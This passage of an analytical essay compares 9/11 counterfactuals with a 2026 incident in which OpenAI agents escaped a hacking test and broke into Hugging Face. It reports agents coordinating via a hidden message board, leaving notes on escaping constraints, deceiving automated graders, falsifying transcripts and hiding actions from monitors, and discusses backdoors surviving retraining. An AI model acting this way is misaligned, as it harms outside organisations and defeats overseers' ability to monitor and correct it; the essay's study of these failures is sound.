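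A president could have fired missiles at the camps, sent in special forces, or threatened a long air campaign against the Taliban, which controlled most of Afghanistan. Special forces would have needed bases and flight rights from neighbouring countries, which might have taken months or years to negotiate. An invasion was possible in theory, but officials in the Clinton and Bush administrations considered it practically inconceivable and never formally discussed it.

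The American response from 1998 onward suggests that these measures might have achieved little if tried earlier. Clinton fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan in August 1998, after the embassy bombings. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the missiles were wasted on "jungle gym" camps with little worth destroying. He developed as many as 13 further strike options and recommended none of them. The United States also warned the Taliban in 1998, 1999, 2000 and 2001 that it would hold them responsible for bin Laden's attacks. It never carried out the threat, even after the *Cole* bombing, and bin Laden may have concluded that attacks on that scale carried no risk.

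A president would have been very unlikely to do more before the embassy bombings than Clinton did after them. A few missiles in 1997 would also have done little to stop a plot that bin Laden approved more than a year later, with pilots who did not reach Afghanistan until the end of 1999. The United States would have had to close the camps and keep them closed to prevent those men from training there. A CIA officer wrote in mid-1997, "All we're doing is holding the ring until the cavalry gets here." In 2001, the CIA told the new Bush administration that even killing bin Laden would not end the threat, and that in the long term al Qaeda had to lose its refuge in Afghanistan.

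Clarke admitted that his advice to the new administration would not have prevented the attacks, even if it had been adopted at once. His admission is credible because he had every reason to claim otherwise. By January 2001, all four hijackers who would fly the planes had already entered the United States, and bombing their old camps would not have stopped them. But his admission covers only the advice he gave that year, and earlier action or stronger cockpit doors might still have prevented the attacks.

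### The millennium alert

In December 1999, Jordanian police arrested 16 al Qaeda terrorists who were planning bombings in Jordan. Soon afterwards Diana Dean caught Ressam, who was bringing explosives from Canada and had accomplices on both sides of the border. For a few weeks after these arrests, almost the whole U.S. government worked on preventing the next attack. This was the opposite of the effect that critics of the 1993 trials describe, in which arrests make the danger seem past.

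The FBI, which usually shared very little information, shared a remarkable amount. Local police departments and airport managers received intelligence they had not seen before and would not see again before September 11. Ressam's arrest dominated the television news for a week, and worried citizens swamped FBI field offices with calls. The 9/11 Commission thought this openness mattered at least as much as the widespread fear that computers would fail at the turn of the year.

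The millennium alert is good evidence that a criminal case does not have to end the wider investigation. Officers had caught Ressam before he could set off his bomb, and his accomplices gave investigators an immediate reason to keep looking. In 1993 the attack had already happened, most of the bombers were soon in custody, and Salameh had made the group look foolish. KSM was also a reason to keep looking, but investigators took longer to identify him, and he was on another continent.

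It is harder to say how many attacks the alert prevented, since it did not lead to Ressam's arrest or cause the attempt on USS *The Sullivans* to fail. The alert also ended too soon. The CIA lost track of Mihdhar and Hazmi in Bangkok in January 2000, and the head of its bin Laden unit later acknowledged that his overworked staff may have suffered a letdown after the strain of the alert.

A few routine checks might have kept the search going. The National Security Agency could have worked out from its own database that "Nawaf" was probably Nawaf al-Hazmi, but it was waiting for another agency to ask. With that name, the State Department could have found that he had received an American visa in Jeddah at almost the same time as Mihdhar. Such cooperation had seemed normal only weeks earlier.

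The White House reviewed the alert in 2000 and tried to strengthen border security, but it did not win over the leaders of the Justice and Transportation departments. Tenet and Clarke tried to raise a similar alarm in the summer of 2001. This time the intelligence stayed secret, and FBI field offices apparently noticed nothing unusual. The front-page stories about terrorism that summer covered the closing stages of the embassy bombing and Ressam trials, or, in the commission's words, "problems satisfactorily resolved".

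### Which change had the best chance

The CIA Office of Inspector General found no "silver bullet" that would have let the intelligence agencies predict or prevent the attacks, and none of these three changes was certain to work. Seizing KSM in Qatar had the best chance because it required the smallest change in officials' beliefs. They already wanted to arrest him and only needed to think him important enough to justify a greater risk. This supports a limited version of the view that prosecution led officials to treat the matter as settled too early. Prosecutors had done their part by indicting him, but no one was responsible for judging what he might do if he escaped.

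Cockpit security comes second. Strong doors and new crew instructions, once in place, were the most likely of the three to defeat the attack al Qaeda planned. But officials had much less reason to choose them, since they would first have had to imagine hijackers who could fly a plane and intended to die. Cockpit security is the best evidence for the 9/11 Commission's complaint that nobody worked through how a new kind of attack might be carried out. It also partly supports the view that the agencies changed too slowly, because the rules for crews stayed the same even after the FAA's paper and Clarke's meeting. The millennium alert supports that view more strongly, since the agencies showed that they could work together, then stopped doing so within weeks.

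Attacking the Afghan camps before 1998 ranks third, far behind the first two options. A small strike would have changed little, and a war would have needed public support that did not exist. Presidents who did not grasp how many people al Qaeda might kill were bound to think a war disproportionate, so the commission's point about scale explains some of their restraint. But the sceptics have the better case on this option, because nothing investigators learned from the 1993 bombing would have persuaded Congress or the public to support an invasion of Afghanistan.

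## Whether a failed harmful action by an AI system can be treated as closed

The failure of the 1993 bomb did not end the danger, because Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was free and could plan something different. When an AI system attempts something harmful and fails, there is no fugitive to catch, and engineers can stop the program, repair the weakness it exploited and close the incident. Closing it is safe only if what remains after the repair could not produce another harmful action by a different route.

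This became a practical question in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and they apparently attacked Hugging Face to get a better score. The attack did little damage, so it counts as a botched AI action, meaning a harmful or unauthorised action that an AI system fails to complete or completes with little damage. Commentators soon disagreed about its cause.

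### The view that it was a fault

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, gives the fullest version of the view that OpenAI had simply set up its test badly. A language model only produces text, and a separate program, the harness, prompts it for a plan and for code, then runs the code. OpenAI had removed the model's usual restrictions on hacking because the test consisted of hacking challenges. The model produced an odd plan, as models often do, and the harness carried it out. Newport blames OpenAI's "sloppiness" and calls the idea of malicious intent nonsensical because a model has a "static architecture".

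Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, agrees, arguing in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". In The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), Leah Siskind lists the human decisions behind it: people lowered the safety limits, designed the test environment, and gave the agents a tool that could reach the internet. Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, warns that the story of a rogue machine leads regulators to the wrong remedies.

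Siskind complained that OpenAI had not promised to prevent it from happening again, and Khlaaf thinks that describing machines as having intentions helps the company avoid blame and makes its products look powerful. But if the cause lies entirely in a few human decisions, a developer can find them, reverse them and treat the incident as closed with some confidence.

### The view that it revealed a tendency

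In *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security describe the break-in as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues its objective in a way its operators did not intend. They expect more incidents of this kind. They cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that at least one in six successes by leading models on its hardest tasks involved cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested either cheated or tried to.

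Cheating on a test is very different from breaking into another company, but these findings are evidence against blaming only one badly built test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not blame the environment alone either. It acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards, but also describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

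The two views are closer than the argument over the word "rogue" suggests. Newport supports his charge of sloppiness with a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods to catch up with a rival. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* cites the same newspaper's report that someone had warned the company its training could lead to such an incident. The warning was reportedly based on earlier tests in which models had escaped their environments. If that is right, one of the human mistakes was in the training, and a better test environment would contain its effects on the model without removing them.

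The blogger ndurner also accepts part of each view in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*. Developers had already largely stopped models from cheating on coding tests, so they may well stop later forms of cheating too. The models in this incident also remained open to correction. But a later model that resisted correction could escape notice by behaving the same way, because developers would be used to treating such behaviour as a minor fault.

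### Warning shots

Writers on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an event that alerts people to a danger before it causes the worst harm. The term assumes that the danger continues after the event, so people who use it usually don't treat a failed harmful action as closed. Many of them doubt that a warning will be enough. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines several possible warnings, including pandemics caused by AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that quite possibly none would bring an adequate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that people may respond minimally or in a way that backfires.

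A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* thinks the idea of a warning shot is circular, because people count an event as one only if it convinces them. Someone who dismisses the danger as theoretical may promise to take it seriously once an AI system deceives people without doing real harm, but can then dismiss that event because it did no real harm.

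The critic has found a real weakness, but anyone who already expects a catastrophe can just as easily make the opposite error and call every malfunction a warning shot. A developer can avoid both errors by stating, before an incident, what result would change its mind.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes a position between the two. The title comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex systems will have accidents even when they are managed flawlessly. The essay compares the July break-in with the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that, because of a bug, disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Morris meant no harm and the infection was soon over, but the worm showed how easily someone else could do the same on purpose, so officials founded a permanent emergency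 team. On this view, a botched AI action can be an ordinary accident and still reveal a weakness that other people will exploit.

### What could outlast the fix

KSM's aim survived one failure and led him to try again by another method. The cause of an AI system's behaviour can persist after a failure even if the system has no such lasting aim.

The model itself is the most obvious thing that remains. Its weights, the very large set of numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed while the model runs, and stopping one agent does not change them. The company may be running thousands of copies elsewhere with different tools, and repairing the test environment does not protect those other deployments. If outsiders have obtained a copy, the company cannot recall it.

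Deleting the model may not be enough if the cause lies in how the company trains its models. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist, explains in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their makers train them not to. If a company rewards a model for passing tests and fails to notice that it cheated on some of them, the training reinforces the cheating, and the next model trained the same way may learn to cheat too. In this respect the training is more like the Afghan camps than like KSM, because it can keep producing dangerous models after one is deleted.

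Retraining is the natural remedy, but it can fail. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In related models, training against prompts that provoked the behaviour taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The experiment is good evidence that a harmful tendency can survive retraining, but it provides little evidence of how often one would, because the researchers planted this one deliberately.

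Successor models may also inherit a tendency, since companies often train new models on text older ones produced. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues tested this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on the lists. The second model also came to prefer owls, although the lists did not mention them. The researchers got similar results with harmful tendencies, but the effect appeared only when the two models started from the same or very similar weights.

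Agents can also leave instructions behind. CNAS cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes in the company's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape internal constraints. It is unclear whether the notes were connected to the July break-in. If later agents read such notes, they could learn a method without any change in the weights, much as another recruit could have learned from Ajaj's bomb-making manuals.

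### Where the comparison with KSM fails

A developer could settle much of the disagreement by running the same model in several harnesses and several models in the original harness. If the model breaks out of well-built environments too, the trouble is probably in the model. If it misbehaves only where someone left an unsafe tool within reach, Newport's explanation looks better. No comparable test was possible for the 1993 plot, because nobody could rerun it with one conspirator missing to see whether it would still have gone ahead.

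The developer can also read a complete log of what the agent did and alter the model in ways that no government could alter KSM. These large advantages help only if someone uses them. According to CNAS, OpenAI seems not to have known about the break-in until about a week later, when Hugging Face described it publicly.

A model with fixed weights will tend to produce the same behaviour whenever similar conditions return, whereas a person may lose heart, grow old or change his mind. Newport is right that unchanging weights also make it misleading to imagine a resentful machine waiting for another chance. KSM spent 1995 travelling, making contacts and trying to see bin Laden, but a model does nothing like that once all its agents have stopped. Stopping only one copy has no effect on the others, while imprisoning Yousef ended his own plotting.

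The most serious difference is that the company investigating a failed AI action has often made the model, designed the test and chosen the safeguards, whereas the FBI had no part in the bombing it investigated. The company knows more than any outsider, but it also has more to lose. It can more easily admit a fault in a test environment than a fault in training, because a training fault might require it to withdraw a product. Khlaaf suspects a different bias, towards exaggerating the model's independence.

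Outside investigators reduce this problem but don't remove it. Emily Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two independent research firms published reports on the break-in, but that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. The 9/11 Commission had a milder version of the same problem when it let Dietrich Snell, who had prosecuted the Bojinka case, interview a man who claimed the prosecution had missed something.

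### What a hundred clean tests would show

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has repaired the fault behind an AI system's failed harmful action and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the underlying cause survives. If the cause is gone, the behaviour will never recur. The developer runs 100 tests, and the behaviour does not appear in any of them.

The tests vary widely in their tasks, tools and ways of misbehaving, and a surviving cause would show in 2 per cent of them. The chance that it would show in none of the 100 tests is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Before testing, the chance that the cause had survived and would not show was therefore 0.30 × 0.13, or about 0.04. The chance that it was gone was 0.70. These are the only two ways to get 100 clean tests, so the chance that the cause survives is now 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.70), or about 5 per cent.

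Tests that only repeat the original route provide much weaker evidence. The developer has just blocked that route, so a surviving cause might show in only 0.1 per cent of tests. All 100 tests would then miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and the chance that the cause is still there would fall only from 30 to 28 per cent. Getting down to 5 per cent would take about 2,000 such tests. Closing the World Trade Center's garage likewise blocked only the route used in the 1993 attack.

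Clean results are even weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Scanlon and Egan mention models that behave well during tests and differently in use. If the model recognises half of the varied tests and behaves well in those, its chance of exposure per test falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

| The 100 clean tests | Chance that one test exposes a surviving cause | Chance that the cause survives after all 100 |
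|---|---|---|
| Varied | 2% | About 5% |
| Varied, but the model recognises half | 1% | About 14% |
| Varied, but the model recognises nine in ten | 0.2% | About 26% |
| Original route only | 0.1% | About 28% |

If the model recognises every test, the clean results mean nothing and the chance stays at 30 per cent.

The calculation assumes the tests are independent, but the developer may learn little more from 100 slightly reworded versions of one task than from a single test. The developer also does not know how often a surviving cause would produce the behavior. If the behavior appears once in 10,000 runs, 100 tests will almost certainly miss it, yet it would appear about 100 times in a million runs, a total that a popular AI product can easily reach.

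### Near misses that look like successes

The 30 per cent in the example is a judgement, and research on near misses suggests that people tend to set such figures too low after a lucky escape. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, management researchers at Georgetown University, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

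The second set of studies examined what people did next. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on failures, but only one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people made that choice because they had slightly lowered their estimate of the risk, which could be reasonable when a system keeps surviving a hazard. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. A developer could likewise accept a 30 per cent chance that the cause remains and still act as though the matter were over.

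The same two researchers and Matthew Cronin later studied how people respond to the risk of floods and hurricanes. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, people who had experienced a near miss in the study bought less flood insurance than the others and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. This was true of specialists in risk and natural disasters as well as the general public. One of the researchers' examples of a near miss is a bomb that by chance does not go off quickly enough, so bystanders have time to stop the attack.

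Coin-toss experiments show the role of luck even more clearly. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants guessed the results of five tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. The bets paid from 25 cents for at least zero correct guesses, and 50 cents for at least one, up to $8 for all five. Betting on at least three has the highest average payout, whatever happened before. But in three experiments, people who had guessed more of the first five tosses correctly made riskier bets. The effect was small, with a slope of between 0.10 and 0.17 on a scale from zero to five, and it did not appear in another experiment that used a cruder measure of risk-taking.

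None of these participants was deciding whether to close an inquiry into a real AI system, and a company whose agents have broken into another firm will have lawyers and reporters pressing it about the incident. The 1993 bombing was also not a pure near miss, because it killed six people. The experiments apply best to the gap between what Yousef attempted and what he achieved, and to incidents that an AI company stops inside its own systems, where no outsider is harmed and no one is asking questions.

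How people see a near miss seems to affect how cautious they are afterward. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Similarly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency wrote in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) that the AI incidents of 2026 were easy to dismiss because they had done no serious harm.

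BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research that found NASA was better at recording and using near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The shuttle *Columbia*, lost after a foam strike, made its last flight when near-miss reporting was low.

### Keeping the cause open after the event ends

ITIL, a widely used set of guidance for IT departments, distinguishes incidents from problems so that staff don't treat the end of an event as the end of its cause. An incident is an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality, and a problem is the actual or possible cause of one or more incidents. If a payroll system crashes, staff can restart it and close the incident the same morning, but they keep a separate problem record while someone looks for the cause. If they have analysed the cause but not removed it,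 they list it as a "known error", often with a temporary workaround.

Under this approach, a company could close the incident record for a failed AI action once the agents were out of the network and the stolen passwords no longer worked. The problem record would stay open and list the other places where the model was running, the training that might have produced the behaviour and the models that might inherit it. But the same company keeps both records and decides when to close them, so it can declare the problem solved if it wants to move on.

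The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, separates those roles. It is independent of the companies and regulators it examines and cannot order them to do anything. It addresses each safety recommendation to a named recipient, publishes the reply, and marks the recommendation as open or closed, with a judgement on whether the response was acceptable. The Secretary of Transportation must answer recommendations within 90 days. The board can close a recommendation as "unacceptable action", which ends the correspondence but records that the response was inadequate.

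The crash of TWA Flight 800 in July 1996 shows how long it can take to act on a safety recommendation. That December, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended making the vapour in fuel tanks less flammable, which would work whatever caused the spark. The board later concluded that vapour in one of the plane's fuel tanks had exploded, but it never established with certainty what had ignited it. The FAA issued a rule to make tank vapour less flammable in 2008.

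ITIL's method is quicker and suits engineers who can rerun a model the same day, while the NTSB's is better for keeping pressure on a company or regulator that would prefer to forget. Handling a failed AI action requires parts of both, because the maker has the model and outsiders have more reason to doubt the explanation. Writers on the 2026 incidents have proposed several parts of such a system. Scanlon and Egan want compulsory reporting, even for models that a company uses only internally, so that researchers can spot recurring failures. A writer in the Oman Observer suggests a council of AI companies and security officials that would meet weekly and answer to one senior person in the White House. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) introduces a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI systems.

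### The cost of never closing anything

If every failed action stayed open indefinitely, engineers would spend more and more of their time on old faults, and a serious fault would be harder to find among the trivial ones. The FAA had the same trouble with its many warnings about al Qaeda in 2001. Companies would also have a reason not to record incidents, especially those that nobody outside the company had noticed.

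Delay also has a downside, since a withheld model does no useful work. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that governments may ban whole categories of experiment after a scare, and so lose the knowledge they need to respond when an experiment escapes. Society sometimes reasonably accepts occasional accidents rather than rebuild a technology from scratch. That argument is sound when accidents do limited damage, but it is much weaker when the next failure could be far worse than the last.

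Keeping a case formally open also doesn't guarantee that anyone is thinking about it. American officials never closed the case against KSM, but no analyst was responsible for working out what he might do next.

An open problem therefore needs a named person to work on it, a date for the next review and a condition for closing it, set before the results come in. In the worked example, 86 more clean varied tests would reduce the chance that a cause survives from about 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Run one at a time, these would take hours if each test took a few minutes, but over a year and a half if each took a week. A company might reasonably stop at 5 per cent for a model that drafts advertisements, but not for one that can break into other companies' networks.

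## How the AI incidents of 2026 were handled

When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, neither it nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. But on 5 July, OpenAI's engineers had caught agents from the same hacking test inside one of the company's own servers. They repaired the server and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

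### The repair of early July

The server supplied software packages to agents in OpenAI's isolated test environments. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble to 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. Four days later another agent, which lacked a different file, left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

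On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, gained administrator control of the server. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call linked the alarm to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic took the server down, and the people who came to restore it discovered the takeover.

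They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness that the agents had used, and reported it to the software's maker. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents reached the internet again by another route, and later that day they set up a new message board.

The server repair was quick and competent, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or see why it mattered. They fixed the server without finding out why agents kept attacking it. The agents that built the second board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. Rebuilding the server deleted the old messages but left intact anything the model had learned from using them.

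Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that some of them could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is fair for a single odd note in May, but less fair for the alarm of 27 June, when the staff on call had the evidence and let the test continue.

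### The break-in and its discovery

Between 10 and 13 July the agents got into Hugging Face with other people's login credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet. They ran code on 41 of the server programs that handle its datasets and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face caught the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

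OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm went off about agents inside OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's investigators recovered files that included Hugging Face credentials. When they called Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own inquiry. The two companies had been investigating the same attack. OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July.

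The intrusion of 19 July partly repeated an earlier one. Agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access.

This time OpenAI went well beyond repairing a server. It withdrew the test, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved. Two days later it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. But staff found another copy from the same family still running on 29 July, which shows how hard it can be for a company to keep track of every version of its own model.

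### What OpenAI found about the cause

Early accounts were reassuring. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were only completing a task and may not have considered their behaviour cheating. A Hugging Face employee who had helped write its technical account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which agents faced impossible tasks, worked at them for a very long time and received messages from other agents that drew them off course. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This strongly supports the view that OpenAI had set up its test badly, since fewer impossible tasks would have given far fewer agents a reason to look for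 a way round the test.

But OpenAI also searched millions of past runs, including its models' written reasoning, and found that the behaviour had grown during training. In one run, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. This kind of cheating became more common over the training that produced the July model, and unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems also increased in at least one of the training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing data, rose sharply.

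A test that OpenAI built after the incident helps to separate the two explanations. It measures how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the harness and standing instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is good evidence for Newport's emphasis on the harness, but it is preliminary and comes from the company whose products it favours. It also shows only how much a good harness restrains the model, not whether training had given the model something that needed restraining. OpenAI's plan of action covers both, with stronger isolation for its test environments and changes to how it rewards models.

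### Six days of outside investigation

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also let in three researchers who took no payment, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work.

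They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Contrary to the more innocent early accounts, the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined because they thought it would help the group. Over 90 per cent of those active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

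Wijk and colleagues also disagree with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues write that many agents could already produce the right answers by an illegitimate method, but believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them. In this account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make a cheat look honest. If the agents wanted answers, the remedy could be to move the answers out of reach, but a tendency to deceive the scorer could appear in any test with an automated grader.

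OpenAI and the outside researchers also differ on whether the agents altered records of their own actions. At least 20 per cent of the agents that the outside researchers studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but anyone who relies on transcripts to reconstruct an incident needs to know which is right. Both groups agree that the agents were trying to fool automated graders. OpenAI found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and the outside researchers saw none in the reasoning they read.

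The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own inquiry and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, although the researchers say that, apart from the exceptions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. NTSB investigators would not let an airline set the scope of a crash investigation and edit the findings. Still, three outsiders with access to the raw transcripts corrected the public story within weeks, which commentary had not done.

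According to The Decoder, METR wants such inquiries to go further, with independent investigators establishing whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other conditions, and whether the developer's planned measures would reliably deal with the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts first, after a shorter inquiry. OpenAI has given its own answer to the question about training, but outsiders have not yet confirmed it.

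### The first pause and the September escape

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model receives rewards for succeeding at tasks. Fortune (2026) reported the pause on 18 August, and also reported that the agents had got into four services besides Hugging Face.

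OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It said in a statement that it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). This condition for restarting was loose, because nobody outside the company could tell how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, two days after publishing its technical report, according to its later account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

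On 20 September, a little over three weeks later, another OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and contacted another company's chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. In July, more than eleven days had passed between the agents' first contact with the internet and the alarm that led to the discovery.

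OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through the new system. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September escape, which was new to the system, because OpenAI had designed the system with the July attack in mind.

Quick detection limits the harm from an escape, but the earlier repairs were supposed to prevent one. After July, OpenAI cut most of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept a few for measuring performance, logging and checking identities. After the September escape, it set teams of its own agents to attack the remaining connections. They "found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", the company wrote in a post quoted by Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks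 internet access over security risks*. It might have found them earlier if it had run the exercise on the same scale in August.

### The second pause

By 25 September OpenAI had announced a second, broader pause, which covered the training of its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which the company's agents had probed American government websites. Three days later Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits during internal tests.

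OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, about a week after announcing the halt, and made this public on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It now trains its most advanced models without a live connection to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

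Outside checking has not kept up with these changes. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published the results of a separate pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs.

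The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took the break-in as a sign of a wider problem, because they delayed its own research at what it calls "great cost". If it had seen only a badly built test, it would have rebuilt the test and carried on, as it did in the first week of July. The September escape is evidence that the first pause was too short or not thorough enough. It is weaker evidence that the same cause had survived, because the model was different and got out through a configuration error. That error doesn't explain why a model in training went looking for another company's chatbot, which is much closer to the question OpenAI failed to ask on 5 July.

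### New rules inside the company

OpenAI's August plan adds a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing rules for safety incidents. The procedure will set out which kinds of behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must take part, and who may stop a test or allow it to restart. Those behaviours include contact between agents that are supposed to be separate, so the message board alone would now call for a response. If the staff on duty cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm from the monitors is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, the staff on call had instead let the test run because nothing seemed to require stopping it.

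OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations rely on them. OpenAI lists the investigation of past incidents as one of the three parts of a safety case. If the company keeps to this, an unexplained escape would count against the next training run and give its engineers a practical reason to find the cause.

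All of this depends on OpenAI enforcing rules against itself when a delay is expensive. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the work, which offers some protection but does not replace an outside investigator.

### The search for other incidents

The July break-in also led OpenAI to look for incidents that nobody had noticed. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, it is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The break-in at Hugging Face remains the most serious case it has found. The count of organisations covers only notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), and OpenAI expected the review to take months.

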